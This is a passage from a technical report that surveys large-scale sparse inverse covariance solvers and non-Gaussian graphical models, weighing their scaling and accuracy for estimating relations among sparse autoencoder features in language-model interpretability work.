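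The check may be practical for SAE features. With 131,072 features and S in memory, checking a target with ten selected neighbours takes about 1.3 million multiplications. Checking every target once takes about 1.7 × 10¹¹, far fewer than the 5 × 10¹² updates that computing S from a billion tokens can take.

With 12 million live features, S no longer fits in memory, but we can work from the stored activations. Apart from a constant, the prediction error is non-zero only on tokens where the target or one of its selected neighbours fires. If the average feature fires once in 40,000 tokens and 300 features are active on each token, checking every target once takes about 10¹⁵ operations for a billion tokens. Dense features among the selected neighbours would raise this number considerably, but it would still be small compared with the 1.7 × 10²¹ operations needed to invert a dense matrix of this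 size.

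## How far do solvers for the whole matrix reach, and what do they approximate?

Separate regressions scale well, but they do not produce a single precision matrix. The graphical lasso does, and the main difficulty in solving it is the term −log det Θ. The gradient of this term is −W, where W is the fitted covariance, which is usually dense within a component even when Θ is very sparse. Large-scale solvers differ mainly in how they compute, approximate or avoid W. Splitting the problem into components first helps every graphical lasso solver, so the hard case is the giant component that often remains.

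### Newton steps on an active set

Hsieh, Sustik and colleagues (2013), in *Sparse Inverse Covariance Matrix Estimation Using Quadratic Approximation*, introduced QUIC, which repeats four steps.

1. Invert the current Θ to get W.
2. Mark a pair as free if its entry in Θ is already non-zero or if |Sᵢⱼ − Wᵢⱼ| exceeds λ. Hold all other entries at zero for this round.
3. Approximate the likelihood near the current Θ by a quadratic function, leave the penalty as it is, and find the best change D to the free entries.
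4. Add D to Θ, shortening the step until the result is positive definite and the objective has fallen far enough.

The quadratic function in step 3 is tr((S − W)D) + ½ tr(WDWD), up to a constant. Minimising it together with the penalty is a lasso problem with one unknown per free pair. The matrix of second derivatives is p² × p², so a naive update of one entry would take about p² operations. QUIC takes only about p, because it uses the fact that this matrix is built entirely from W.

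If QUIC starts from a diagonal Θ, the free pairs in the first round are exactly the links, meaning the pairs with |Sᵢⱼ| above λ. QUIC recomputes the free set every round, so it can recover hidden edges that a pairwise screen loses. In the example where A and C are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of 0.6 with B, and λ is 0.1, only A–B and B–C are free in the first round. After that step, the fitted covariance of A and C is about 0.39, while their sample covariance is still zero. The difference exceeds λ, so A–C becomes free in the second round and gets its edge.

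Newton steps converge very fast close to the solution, and a few rounds are often enough. But each round takes a lot of computation and memory, because QUIC computes and stores all of W. In *Large-Scale Sparse Inverse Covariance Estimation via Thresholding and Max-Det Matrix Completion*, Zhang, Fattahi and Sojoudi (2018) ran QUIC on a laptop with 16 GB of memory, and it handled about 15,000 variables within their time limits of two to three hours.

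### A million variables on one machine

BigQUIC, the successor from Hsieh and colleagues, solves problems with a million variables on a single machine. It keeps only a small share of W's columns in memory and recomputes the others when it needs them. To compute column j, it solves Θw = eⱼ by conjugate gradients, an iterative method that only multiplies Θ by vectors, which is fast when Θ is sparse. It clusters the variables so that most edges fall within blocks, which means the columns it needs next are usually already in memory.

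The iterative method stops early, so the second derivatives are inexact. Hsieh and colleagues prove that BigQUIC can still converge faster than any fixed rate, and it converges to the same solution as QUIC. The approximation affects only the intermediate steps and the running time.

BigQUIC is weak on graphs that do not cluster. In *Learning Massive-scale Partial Correlation Networks in Clinical Multi-omics Studies with HP-ACCORD*, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2024) point out that the largest number of neighbours of any variable limits BigQUIC, because a variable with edges into many blocks makes it recompute columns repeatedly. They put its practical limit below 100,000 variables for graphs like those in biology. On their own data, with 285,358 variables, BigQUIC finished only when the penalty was so high that the estimate had no edges. A feature graph with hubs could cause the same problem.

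### Factorisations, GPUs and random draws

SQUIC, another extension of QUIC to very large problems, uses sparse Cholesky factors. A Cholesky factor of Θ is a triangular matrix L with LLᵀ = Θ, and its diagonal gives log det Θ directly. The factor can have many more non-zero entries than Θ, depending on the graph and the order of the variables. Atchadé and colleagues had so much difficulty finding a good order that MATLAB factorised their sparse matrices faster when it treated them as dense.

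Shalom, Treister and Yavneh (2022), in *pISTA*, designed a solver for GPUs, which are fast at dense matrix multiplication but slow at irregular sparse operations. Their method needs no extra inversion to get the inverse of the second-derivative matrix, because that inverse is built from Θ. A change of variables makes the quadratic part trivial but the penalty complicated. To handle the penalty, pISTA predicts each entry's sign after the step, which gives a simple formula for updating all entries at once, and then checks that the objective has fallen. The predictions affect only the steps, and the method still converges to the graphical lasso solution.

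With 1,000 variables and 30 samples, pISTA took 0.03 to 0.10 seconds on a GPU and 0.3 to 1.4 seconds on CPUs. It does not exploit sparsity, so for p variables its memory use grows as p² and its computation as p³. Shalom and colleagues intend it for problems with fewer than about 10,000 variables. It could therefore solve one block of a feature graph quickly, but not a whole dictionary.

Atchadé and colleagues replace W with an average over random draws. If we draw N vectors from a Gaussian with precision matrix Θ, their sample covariance is a noisy version of W, and computing it takes less work than exact inversion when N is below p. Increasing N over time lets the estimate settle. The method is guaranteed to save computation only if p is at least κ²/ε, where ε is the accuracy we want and κ is the largest eigenvalue of the solution divided by the smallest. Near-duplicate features are a problem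 here too, because they raise κ. Two features with a correlation of 0.99 give a κ of about 199 when λ is very small, so p would have to be about 4 million for an accuracy of 0.01.

### Thresholding and then completing the matrix

Zhang and colleagues avoid searching for the edges. They use a graphical lasso that leaves the diagonal unpenalised and proceed as follows.

1. Move every off-diagonal entry of S towards zero by λ, and set it to zero if it was no larger than λ.
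2. Treat the remaining non-zero pairs, which are the links, as the edges.
3. Find the Θ that is zero for all other pairs and whose inverse matches the shrunken covariances on the edges.

The inverse fills in covariances for the unlinked pairs in the way that gives the largest determinant, so step 3 is called maximum-determinant completion. This step is much easier than the graphical lasso because we already know where the zeros are.

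The result equals the graphical lasso solution under three conditions, after rescaling the shrunken matrix to have ones on its diagonal. The shrunken matrix must be positive definite. Every edge must have a partial correlation with the same sign as its marginal correlation. For every unlinked pair, the filled-in covariance must be small enough to stay within λ of the sample covariance. The theorem guarantees the last condition through a worst-case bound over all matrices with the same links, but this bound is hard to compute. Zhang and colleagues consider the conditions mild, because they always hold when λ is large enough.

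At lower penalties, thresholding can miss an edge that the graphical lasso finds, as it does with the hidden edge between A and C. With λ at 0.1, the shrunken covariances of A–B and B–C are both 0.5, so the completion gives A–C a covariance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The sample covariance of A–C is zero, so the difference exceeds λ and the third condition fails. The two methods agree only once λ reaches about 0.18, when the graphical lasso loses the edge too.

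More generally, whenever the conditions hold, the edges of the graphical lasso are the pairs whose marginal correlation exceeds λ. The graphical lasso would then estimate the strengths better than a marginal-correlation graph does, but the edges would be exactly the same. So on a dictionary where this shortcut is exact, it would not help someone who wants the graph in order to remove indirect relations.

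The headline result of 200,000 variables in less than an hour on a laptop comes from a run that took under 33 minutes and covered only the completion step, on nearly banded patterns fixed beforehand. The tests of the full procedure used 5,000 samples and graphs from applications such as circuit simulation. The largest ordinary graphical lasso problem had 105,676 variables and took 46 minutes. A run with 201,062 variables took 67 minutes, but it started from a list of possible edges and only had to identify the 30 per cent that were absent.

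On problems that QUIC could also solve, the new method was 11 times faster on average, and the objective values differed by at most 0.04 per cent. This is good evidence that the two solutions are about equally close to optimal, although their weak edges may still differ. The speed also depends on the graph, because the completion step adds pairs to the pattern so that it can factorise the matrix. The time for this step grows in proportion to p only if it adds few pairs. In a large random graph with several links per feature, the number of added pairs grows roughly as p².

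### Replacing the likelihood

CONCORD removes W from the problem altogether. In the form given by Lee and colleagues, it minimises

−Σᵢ log Θᵢᵢ + ½ tr(ΘSΘ) + λ Σᵢ≠ⱼ |Θᵢⱼ|

The log-determinant now involves only the diagonal. The second term is half the sum, over all features, of Θᵢᵢ² times the mean squared error of predicting feature i from the others with coefficients −Θᵢⱼ/Θᵢᵢ. CONCORD therefore fits all the nodewise regressions at once, with their coefficients constrained to come from one symmetric matrix. Statisticians call such an objective a pseudolikelihood. Minimizing it does not guarantee a positive definite estimate.

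*Communication-Avoiding Optimization Methods for Distributed Massive-Scale Sparse Inverse Covariance Estimation* (Koanantakool, Ali and colleagues, 2017) presents HP-CONCORD, which solves this problem on many machines. Each iteration computes the product ΘS, takes a step down the gradient, and moves every off-diagonal entry towards zero by an amount proportional to λ, so that small entries become exactly zero. Matrix multiplication is much easier to divide among machines than matrix inversion. One version computes S once and reuses it, which is best when there are many samples, while the other works from the data table X and never forms S. HP-CONCORD also stores extra copies of some matrices so that machines exchange less data, which made one test five times faster.

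HP-CONCORD fitted 1.28 million variables in about 17 minutes on 1,024 nodes with 24 cores each, or about 290 node-hours. BigQUIC, which can use only one node, had not finished the same problem after four days. On a single node, the two solvers were about equally fast on chains, but HP-CONCORD was about ten times faster on random graphs with 60 neighbours per variable.

However, the pseudolikelihood changes the estimate. Lee and colleagues show that even with unlimited data and no penalty, CONCORD does not generally recover Θ unless Θ has ones on its diagonal. For the chain A–B–C, with exact correlations and no penalty, CONCORD adds a false edge between A and C with a partial correlation of about 0.075. This edge disappears once the penalty λ reaches about 0.28, while the true edges last until 0.8. The graphical lasso needs a λ of at least 0.62 to remove the same edge, so CONCORD does better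 on this graph despite its bias.

Lee and colleagues correct the bias by letting the matrix be asymmetric. Their estimator, ACCORD, minimises

−Σᵢ log Ωᵢᵢ + ½ tr(ΩSΩᵀ) + λ Σᵢⱼ |Ωᵢⱼ|

Row i of ACCORD's target matrix Ω is row i of Θ divided by √Θᵢᵢ, so the two matrices have zeros in the same places. ACCORD's objective is a sum over rows, so the method closely resembles the nodewise lasso, except that it also estimates each feature's prediction error. On the chain, it finds the correct edges at every λ below about 0.6, the point at which the true edges disappear from the estimate. Its distributed version, HP-ACCORD, ran on simulated data with up to a million variables and about ten neighbours each.

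They also applied it to 285,358 measurements of gene activity and DNA methylation (chemical marks on DNA) in liver cancer. The resulting graph identified the proteins that control gene activity with higher specificity than a graph of the 15,598 gene-activity variables alone, and with equal sensitivity. This is a reason not to drop most of the variables to make the problem small enough to solve, which is also tempting with SAE features.

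### The largest runs side by side

The figures for QUIC come from Zhang and colleagues' tests, and those for BigQUIC from Koanantakool and colleagues' tests.

| Solver | Variables | Samples | Hardware | Time | What it approximates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUIC | 14,734 | 5,000 | Laptop | 12 min | Nothing, up to its tolerance |
| BigQUIC | 640,000 | 100 | One 24-core node | Under 4 days | Columns of W |
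| pISTA | 1,000 | 30 | One GPU | 0.1 s | The Newton step |
| Thresholding and completion | 105,676 | 5,000 | Laptop | 46 min | The edges, by the links |
| The same, with possible edges listed | 201,062 | 5,000 | Laptop | 67 min | The edges, by the links |
| HP-CONCORD | 1,280,000 | 100 | 1,024 nodes | 17 min | The likelihood |

The two largest runs used chain graphs, in which each variable has at most two neighbours. On random graphs with 60 neighbours per variable and 100 samples, BigQUIC finished within four days for 160,000 variables but not for 320,000.

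The number of samples is a bigger limitation, because with 100 samples, chance correlations among a million unrelated variables reach well above 0.5. The largest runs show that the computation finishes at this size, but they provide little evidence about whether such a graph would be correct.

### How accurate are the graphs?

Koanantakool and colleagues measured accuracy on smaller problems, with a quarter as many samples as variables. At 40,000 variables, HP-CONCORD had a positive predictive value of 99.94 per cent, compared with 99.78 per cent for BigQUIC. They conclude that HP-CONCORD recovers the graph better.

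The positive predictive value is the share of reported edges that are true, and the false discovery rate is the share that are false. The two always add up to 100 per cent, so the second adds no information. Neither counts missed edges, so a method that reported only the ten most obvious edges could have a positive predictive value of 100 per cent. The figures are also the best over a range of penalties, and finding the best penalty requires knowing the true graph.

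The unreported share of true edges recovered is probably low. The true precision matrices are strictly diagonally dominant, meaning that each diagonal entry exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the others in its row. With 60 neighbours per variable, the average partial correlation must therefore be below 1/60, or about 0.017. At 40,000 variables there were 10,000 samples, so a typical chance correlation was 0.01 and the largest were around 0.06. An estimator that reports almost no false edges under these conditions has probably missed many true ones.

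Diagonal dominance also excludes structures that matter for SAE features. One is the hidden edge between A and C. Another is a family in which a general feature fires on 1 per cent of tokens and nine specific features, which never fire together, cover 90 per cent of those tokens. In the general feature's row of Θ, the entries for the nine specific features add up to almost three times the diagonal entry. Zhang and colleagues' test matrices are also diagonally dominant.

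The best evidence from real data is Koanantakool and colleagues' study of brain scans, which covered 91,282 points on the brain's surface. They estimated a graph for each of 88 combinations of two penalties, taking about 37 minutes per graph, and then clustered the points. For comparison, they built marginal-correlation graphs by keeping only the strongest 0.01 to 1 per cent of the entries of S. They scored each clustering by its agreement with a published map of brain regions.

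The partial-correlation graph best matched the published map in both hemispheres when clustered with a method based on persistent homology, a branch of topology. These clusters identified a region involved in hearing and another involved in eye movement, both of which the marginal-correlation graphs missed. However, Louvain, a standard clustering method, missed them too, even on the partial-correlation graph. Removing indirect relations therefore seems to have helped, but only with the right clustering method. The settings for all the approaches were chosen using the published map, and agreement between clusters does not establish that individual edges are correct.

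### The penalty sets the cost

Lowering λ adds edges, which slows nearly every solver. QUIC has more free pairs, BigQUIC needs more columns of W, Cholesky factors become denser, and HP-CONCORD's work per iteration grows in proportion to the average number of neighbours. In one of Shalom and colleagues' tests, the true matrix had 2,998 non-zero entries. Lowering λ from 0.6 to 0.4 raised the estimate's count from 2,959 to about 25,300 and made pISTA four times slower on ordinary processors.

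Choosing λ by cross-validation multiplies this running time. Ten candidate values and five splits of the data require 50 solutions, and the lowest values of λ take the longest to solve. At 17 minutes each, 50 solutions would occupy the 1,024 nodes for 14 hours.

Eftekhari, Vega and colleagues (2026), in *The Regularization Parameter*, replace the search with a formula that gives every pair its own penalty:

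Λᵢⱼ = erf⁻¹(1 − c/p) √(2Vᵢⱼ/k), with Vᵢⱼ = SᵢᵢSⱼⱼ + Sᵢⱼ²

The penalty depends on how much a covariance would vary if we recomputed it from k randomly chosen samples, where k is usually n/2. For Gaussian data, its variance would be Vᵢⱼ/k. The inverse error function, erf⁻¹, then sets the penalty so that a pair whose covariance already fits perfectly without an edge would exceed the penalty by chance with probability c/p, which gives each feature about c false alarms. The user chooses c, and Eftekhari and colleagues suggest setting it to a generous guess at the number of true neighbours.

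A comparison of the formula with cross-validation used simulated data with up to 2,048 variables and half as many samples. Solving once with the formula was about a thousand times faster than running the cross-validated graphical lasso. Cross-validation gave slightly more accurate matrices but the densest graphs, while the formula was better at identifying which entries were zero.

They also tested it on two real datasets. The first covers 100 genes in 60 people, and a slower Bayesian method supplied the reference graph. The F1 score combines the share of reported edges that are correct with the share of reference edges found, and a perfect score is 1.

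| Method | Entries per gene | Reference edges found | F1 score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, c = 1 | 2.3 | 26% | 0.36 | < 0.01 s |
| Formula, c = 5 | 5.8 | 56% | 0.43 | < 0.01 s |
| Formula, c = 30 | 14.3 | 78% | 0.28 | 0.02 s |
| Graphical lasso, cross-validated | 13.3 | 77% | 0.30 | 4.07 s |

With c at 5, about 35 per cent of the reported edges are in the reference graph, compared with 19 per cent for cross-validation. With c at 30, the formula is no more accurate than cross-validation. Using the formula therefore means choosing c instead of λ, and although c is easier to guess, its value still affects accuracy.

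The second dataset covers 718 brain regions. When c was 5, splitting the graph in two separated outer from deeper regions with 73 per cent accuracy. Two cross-validated solvers reached 51 and 53 per cent, but one of them had failed to converge, which makes the comparison less impressive. CLIME reached 70 per cent, but took 3.7 hours instead of about a second.

For 131,072 standardised features, a billion tokens and c = 30, the formula gives a penalty of about 0.00016 for weakly correlated pairs. That is too low for the rarest features, where a single joint firing by chance gives a correlation of about 0.001. The variance formula assumes Gaussian data, and Eftekhari and colleagues warn that its values can be too low for heavy-tailed data. Reducing k raises the penalty, which partly corrected for this in their tests, but their data were far less extreme than SAE activations.

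### Optimisation error and statistical error

The error in a solver's estimate of Θ has two parts. Optimisation error is the distance from the solver's output to the exact minimiser of the objective, and more computation reduces it. Statistical error is the distance from that minimiser to the true Θ, and it comes from the limited sample and the penalty.

In most published tests, statistical error is far larger than optimisation error. In the chain with exact correlations and λ at 0.1, the true entry for A–B is −2.22, but the exact graphical lasso solution has −0.85. The penalty causes this error of 1.37, so a better solver cannot remove it. For ACCORD, Lee and colleagues prove an upper bound on the statistical error that is proportional to λ times the square root of the number of non-zero entries. ACCORD's optimisation error shrinks by at least a constant factor with every iteration, so it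 soon becomes negligible. CONCORD's older algorithm has no such guarantee, and stopping it early could leave a substantial error.

It therefore makes more sense to improve the estimator than to compute its solution to more digits. Lee and colleagues propose estimating again with a smaller penalty, allowing only the edges already found. Another option is a penalty that levels off for large entries and so shrinks them less. Such penalties make the problem non-convex, and the usual approach solves between 4 and 20 graphical lasso problems in sequence. *A block-coordinate descent framework for non-convex composite optimization* (Lauga, 2026) moves on to the next problem before finishing the current one, which reduced the number of iterations by a factor of up to 100 with similar accuracy. The method provably converges, though not necessarily to the best solution.

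*Relaxed Sparsest-Permutation Formulation for Causal Discovery at Scale* (Oh, Oh and Park, 2026) goes further in trading numerical accuracy for speed. It finds directed graphs by approximately factorising an estimated precision matrix, keeping entries only where that matrix is non-zero. The method matched the accuracy of much slower ones and scaled to 10,000 variables, but it relies on the estimated matrix having its zeros in the right places.

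With a billion tokens, optimisation error could matter again, because sampling errors for common features would be around 0.0002 at most and we would set λ at about that level. Shalom and colleagues use a common stopping rule: the remaining violations of the optimality conditions must add up to less than 1 per cent, or 0.1 per cent, of the sum of the absolute entries of Θ. For 131,072 standardised features, the 1 per cent rule would allow violations of 0.001, five times λ, at about 650,000 pairs. Each feature would be in about ten of these pairs on average, enough to change much of a sparse graph. A solver for such data would need a much stricter rule, or a separate check of each pair near the threshold. For rare features, statistical error would still be larger than optimisation error.

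### From a million variables to 34 million

The largest Claude dictionary is 26 times as wide as the largest HP-CONCORD problem and has almost 700 times as many pairs, but arithmetic is not the main obstacle. Once S is available, HP-CONCORD needs about 2dp² operations for each trial step, where p is the number of features and d is the average number of neighbours. With 20 neighbours and 570 trial steps, in line with its published runs, 34 million features would take about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, or seven hours at 10¹⁵ operations per second. Real machines would take longer because they multiply sparse matrices less efficiently than that.

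Memory limits how far these solvers reach. The version of HP-CONCORD that reuses S keeps three p by p matrices, which at 4 bytes per entry would take 13.5 PB for all 34 million features and 1.7 PB for the 12 million live ones. Both HP-CONCORD and HP-ACCORD treat S as dense. For SAE features, S is a sparse matrix plus a rank-one term, so a solver could compute ΘS from the non-zero activations a few rows at a time and store only the entries that the penalty doesn't set to zero. This would avoid the p by p matrices, but its speed on a real dictionary is untested.

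For 131,072 features, the same three matrices take about 206 GB, and the computation needs about 1/65,000 as many arithmetic operations. A single large server could therefore use existing methods to estimate the whole graph for a typical public SAE, without first dividing the features into blocks or discarding any pairs.

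## What does a partial correlation mean for features that are almost always zero?

Existing solvers can estimate a precision matrix for a typical public SAE. But because SAE activations are not Gaussian, a missing edge between two features does not guarantee that they are independent given all the others.

### What a zero entry still means

The algebra that links Θ to regression uses only covariances, so it holds for any distribution. A zero in Θ means that two features are uncorrelated once the best linear prediction from all the other features is subtracted from each. Shrivastava and Chajewska call the graphical lasso sensible even for non-Gaussian data, because its objective still measures a kind of distance between matrices. This supports using it to estimate Θ, but doesn't show that the zeros in Θ match the pairs of features that are conditionally independent.

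Uncorrelated features can still be closely related. Suppose a general feature fires on 10 per cent of tokens and a specific one on 1 per cent, always together with the general one. If each feature's strength is constant whenever it fires, their correlation is 0.30. Now suppose the specific feature partly absorbs the general one, so the general one fires at only about 9 per cent of its usual strength when both fire. The general feature also averages about 9 per cent of its usual strength across the tokens where the specific one doesn't fire, because it is zero on most of them. The correlation is therefore zero.

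An edge can also join features that are independent given the rest. Suppose A responds to French and B to legal text, each on 10 per cent of tokens and independently of the other. C and D respond to two aspects of French legal text. Each fires on a random half of the tokens where A and B both fire, and nowhere else. Once we know whether A and B fire, C gives no further information about D. But the partial correlation of C and D given A and B is 0.45, close to their marginal correlation of 0.50. A linear prediction adds a fixed amount when A fires and another when B fires, so it cannot represent an increase that occurs only when both fire. The predictions of C and D both miss this increase on the same tokens, so their errors are correlated however many tokens we collect.

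### When the inverse covariance matches the graph

Loh and Wainwright (2012), in *Structure estimation for discrete graphical models*, worked out when Θ has the right zeros for variables that are either on or off. The true graph joins two variables unless they are independent given all the others. If removing a single variable from this graph would disconnect two others, their entry in Θ is zero. Θ therefore has the right zeros for any tree, and for any graph made of fully connected groups that meet only at single variables. For these graphs, running the graphical lasso and then setting small entries to zero finds all sufficiently strong edges. This requires a condition similar to irrepresentability and on the order of d² log p samples, where d is the largest number of neighbours any variable has.

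The result does not cover C and D, because disconnecting them requires removing both A and B. Loh and Wainwright's counterexample is a ring of four variables, each directly related to the two beside it. Opposite variables are independent given the other two, but Θ has no zeros, so it gives false edges between them. These edges are very weak. With the paper's settings, opposite variables have a partial correlation of about 0.003, compared with about 0.10 for neighbours, so a moderate penalty would remove the false edges and keep the true ones. The problem is much worse in the French legal example because C and D depend on a combination of features.

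Adding products of variables can correct the graph. For example, adding A × B makes the entry for C and D zero. But we need to know the graph to choose which products to add, and 131,072 features have 8.6 billion pairwise products. For each variable, Loh and Wainwright keep only a few candidates with the strongest marginal relations to it, then regress the variable on products of up to d of them. On simulated graphs with up to 256 variables, this method needed about as many samples as logistic regression. They recommend it only for graphs with few neighbours per variable, since the number of samples it requires grows exponentially with d.

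### Predicting whether a feature fires

Logistic regression predicts the probability that a feature fires, and ignores how strongly. Ravikumar, Wainwright and Lafferty (2010), in *High-dimensional Ising model selection using ℓ1-regularized logistic regression*, use it in place of the linear regressions of the nodewise lasso. With xⱼ equal to 1 when feature j fires and 0 otherwise, the model is

log odds that feature i fires = θᵢ + Σⱼ θᵢⱼ xⱼ

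with a penalty on the absolute values of the θᵢⱼ. If the data follow an Ising model, θᵢⱼ is zero exactly when i and j are independent given the rest, whatever the shape of the graph. The method copes with C and D, because large coefficients on A and B and a very negative θᵢ keep the probability near zero unless both fire. (The penalty shrinks those coefficients, so a weak false edge may remain.) It also finds the partly absorbed feature, which still counts as firing when it is weak.

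Ravikumar and colleagues prove that on the order of d³ log p samples are enough, again under a condition like irrepresentability. Their simulations had at most 225 variables. On star-shaped graphs of 64 variables, the method was competitive with the Chow–Liu algorithm, even though Chow–Liu is designed for trees and was given the true number of edges. But their model has no θᵢ and codes the two states as −1 and 1, so every variable is on half the time, which makes it much more informative than a feature that fires once in 1,300 tokens.

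The reported running time for a general solver is of order max(n, p) p³. For 131,072 features and a billion tokens, that is about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, or 70 years at 10¹⁵ operations per second. Sparse activations would make this far more practical. With 100 active features per token, one gradient step for one feature takes a pass over 10¹¹ non-zero entries, so a step for every feature takes about 13 seconds at the same speed. Logistic regression still needs a pass over the tokens at every step, whereas linear regression only needs S, which we compute once.

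### Hidden Gaussian variables

A Gaussian copula keeps the activation strengths. It assumes that each feature is an increasing function of a hidden Gaussian variable, and the graph describes dependencies among the hidden variables. In the rank-based version, we rank a feature's activations, replace each rank with the matching quantile of a normal distribution, and run any Gaussian method on the result. This takes little extra computation and removes skew, but it leaves ties in place. A feature that is zero on 99.9 per cent of tokens has the same rank on all those tokens, so the spike at zero remains.

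A truncated copula models the zeros by assuming that a feature is zero whenever its hidden variable is below some threshold. People usually fit it by computing a rank correlation for each pair of features and finding the hidden correlation that would produce it. This method fails for rare features. If two of them never fire together in the sample, their rank correlation is as low as their firing rates allow, and the matching hidden correlation is −1. Most pairs of rare features never fire together in any sample we could practically collect, so most of the matrix would be −1. These values cannot form a valid correlation matrix, because three variables cannot all have a correlation of −1 with one another. We could pull the estimates towards zero, but the result would then depend more on the correction than on the data.

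The hidden correlation also has to fit both how often two features fire together and how strongly they fire when they do. In a partly absorbed pair, the features often fire together, which suggests a positive correlation, but the general feature fires weakly when they do, which suggests a negative one.

### Separating whether from how strongly

Biologists have a similar problem with measurements of gene activity in single cells, where many genes read zero. For such data, McDavid, Gottardo and colleagues (2016), in *Graphical Models for Zero-Inflated Single Cell Gene Expression*, propose a hurdle model, which describes separately whether a gene is active and how active it is. If y holds the activations and v has a 1 for each active variable and a 0 for the rest, the log density is

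vᵀGv + vᵀHy − ½ yᵀKy − C

G relates whether one variable is active to whether another is active. H relates whether one is active to how strong the other is, and K relates their strengths. Each pair has four numbers, one each in G and K and two in H, and the two variables are independent given the others only if all four are zero. A partly absorbed pair would have a positive entry in G and a negative one in H.

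The constant C is a sum over all 2^p combinations of active variables, which is impossible to compute for large p. McDavid and colleagues avoid it by fitting one regression per variable, with a penalty that sets all four numbers for a pair to zero together. Like logistic regression, fitting these regressions requires going back to the data at every step.

Their simulations used between 100 and 12,500 samples and up to 500 variables, in a network modelled on the bacterium *E. coli*. They compared the hurdle model with other methods, including linear and logistic regression and the rank-based copula, by how many true edges each found while keeping false edges below 10 per cent. The hurdle model could beat every other method when the variables were related in all of these ways, but logistic regression was better when only the on–off states were related. With 100 samples from the 500-variable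 network, every method except the hurdle model produced more than 20 per cent false edges.

The choice of model greatly affects the graph estimated from real data. McDavid and colleagues fitted graphs of about 24 edges to 65 genes in 465 immune cells. The logistic and hurdle graphs had no edges in common. A linear method shared about a third of its edges with the hurdle graph when fitted to centred data, but about 60 per cent with the logistic graph when fitted to raw data. McDavid and colleagues attribute the raw-data result to the gap between zero and a typical non-zero value, which was large compared with the variation among the non-zero values.

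Much of the variance of many SAE features probably comes from whether they fire, rather than how strongly. If a rare feature has mean m and standard deviation s on the tokens where it fires, whether it fires accounts for about m² / (m² + s²) of its variance. If s is half of m, that is 80 per cent. A partial correlation between two such features therefore mostly measures whether they fire together, even if we use the full activations.

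The largest hurdle graph in the paper covers 4,431 mouse genes but was estimated from only 65 cells, so it is weak evidence about accuracy. It does suggest that hubs depend on the model, since 2.5 per cent of the connected genes accounted for half of the edges in the linear graph, compared with 7 per cent in the hurdle graph. *Directed Graphical Models and Causal Discovery for Zero-Inflated Data* (Yu, Drton and Shojaie, 2020) extends hurdle models to directed graphs. It proves that, under a weak assumption, data from these models determine the direction of every edge, which Gaussian data generally do not.

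| Method | What a missing edge means, if the model is right | Use of the tokens | Most variables tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphical lasso | No linear relation given the rest | Once, to compute S | About 1 million, simulated |
| Logistic regression | Firing is independent given the rest | At every step | 500 simulated, 4,431 real |
| Rank-based copula | Hidden variables are independent given the rest | Once, after ranking | 500, simulated |
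| Hurdle model | Firing and strength are independent given the rest | At every step | 500 simulated, 4,431 real |

None of the data in these tests are as sparse as SAE features. The 65 genes were active 27 per cent of the time on average, and McDavid and colleagues kept only the mouse genes that were active in at least 20 per cent of the cells.

### Features computed from one vector

SAE features have a further complication that genes do not, because they are all computed from one much shorter activation vector, which has 3,584 entries in Gemma 2 9B. Before the function σ sets negative values to zero, every feature is a linear function of this vector. The features' covariance matrix at that stage therefore has rank at most 3,584, fewer than the number of features, so it has no inverse.

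Applying σ breaks this pattern more for some features than for others. If the input to σ were Gaussian, an on–off feature active on 40 per cent of tokens would still share 62 per cent of its variance with that input, while a feature active on one token in 1,000 would share only about 1 per cent. Shared directions should therefore mostly affect the common features, although real inputs are not Gaussian and may behave differently.

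Many features can also depend on something that is not in the dictionary, such as the genre of the text or a part of the activation vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Leaving out such a hidden variable has the same effect as cutting a feature out of its block: it adds false edges among everything connected to it. The precision matrix of the features we do observe is

Θ = K − L

where K is the sparse matrix we want, with the edges that remain given the hidden variables, and L contains the false relations. The rank of L is at most the number of hidden variables, but it can have non-zero entries for every pair of features.

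Chandrasekaran, Parrilo and Willsky (2010), in *Latent variable graphical model selection via convex optimization*, estimate both parts together by minimising

−log det(K − L) + tr(S(K − L)) + λ(γ Σ|Kᵢⱼ| + tr L)

with K − L positive definite and no negative eigenvalues in L. The trace of L is the sum of its eigenvalues, so penalising it sets many of them to zero, just as the lasso does with coefficients. The number γ balances the two penalties.

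We can separate K from L only if K has few nonzero entries in each row and each hidden variable affects many features. If K contains a tightly connected cluster, the method may wrongly attribute the cluster to a hidden variable. This is a concern for SAEs because their features seem to fire in clusters.

On monthly returns of 84 large American companies, the method found five hidden variables and 135 edges, while the graphical lasso used 646 edges and fit the data less well. The strongest remaining edges included AT&T–Verizon and Microsoft–Dell. We would also want to remove broad influences from SAE features and keep the specific relations between them.

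But adding the low-rank part does not always help. *Discussion* (2012), a published reply to the paper, reports a small simulation in which it brought no improvement when there were as many samples as variables, even though the data contained hidden variables. A second reply, also called *Discussion* (2012), raises the question of whether the method would do as well as the graphical lasso when there are no hidden variables. The theory of Chandrasekaran and colleagues also requires a larger penalty, with λ proportional to √(p/n) instead of √(log p / n). For 131,072 features and a billion tokens, √(p/n) is about 0.011, roughly a hundred times larger than √(log p / n), so many weak edges could be lost.

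### Does sparse-plus-low-rank estimation scale?

The largest published tests found for this report use far fewer variables than an SAE dictionary has features. *Alternating Direction Methods for Latent Variable Gaussian Graphical Model Selection* (2012) describes one of the standard solvers and calls the problem very challenging at large sizes. *Speeding Up Latent Variable Gaussian Graphical Model Estimation via Nonconvex Optimizations* (2017) presents a faster method, which writes L as the product of a narrow matrix and its transpose and keeps only a fixed number of the largest entries in the sparse part. With 5,000 variables, 10 hidden variables and 200,000 samples, the method took 446 seconds on a laptop. Two earlier solvers took about 21,000 and 33,500 seconds and were slightly less accurate.

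Each step takes time proportional to p² times the number of hidden variables. With 131,072 features and still 10 hidden variables, the same number of steps would take the laptop about three and a half days, if it had enough memory. A server would be faster, but thousands of shared directions would slow it down again. The method also starts by inverting S, which takes p³ operations and is impossible if any feature is dead.

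*Learning Gaussian Graphical Models with Latent Confounders* (2021) describes a simpler approach, which subtracts the leading principal components from S and then runs the graphical lasso on the remainder. For SAE features, we can find these components by multiplying S with vectors. This only requires passes over the non-zero activations, so it should work even for very wide dictionaries. But a large group of related features can itself form a leading component, and removing it would delete real edges. In the paper's simulations, estimating K and L together clearly beat the ordinary graphical lasso only when the low-rank part was large, so it would make sense to check how much of S the leading components explain before using either method.

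### Neighbouring tokens are not independent

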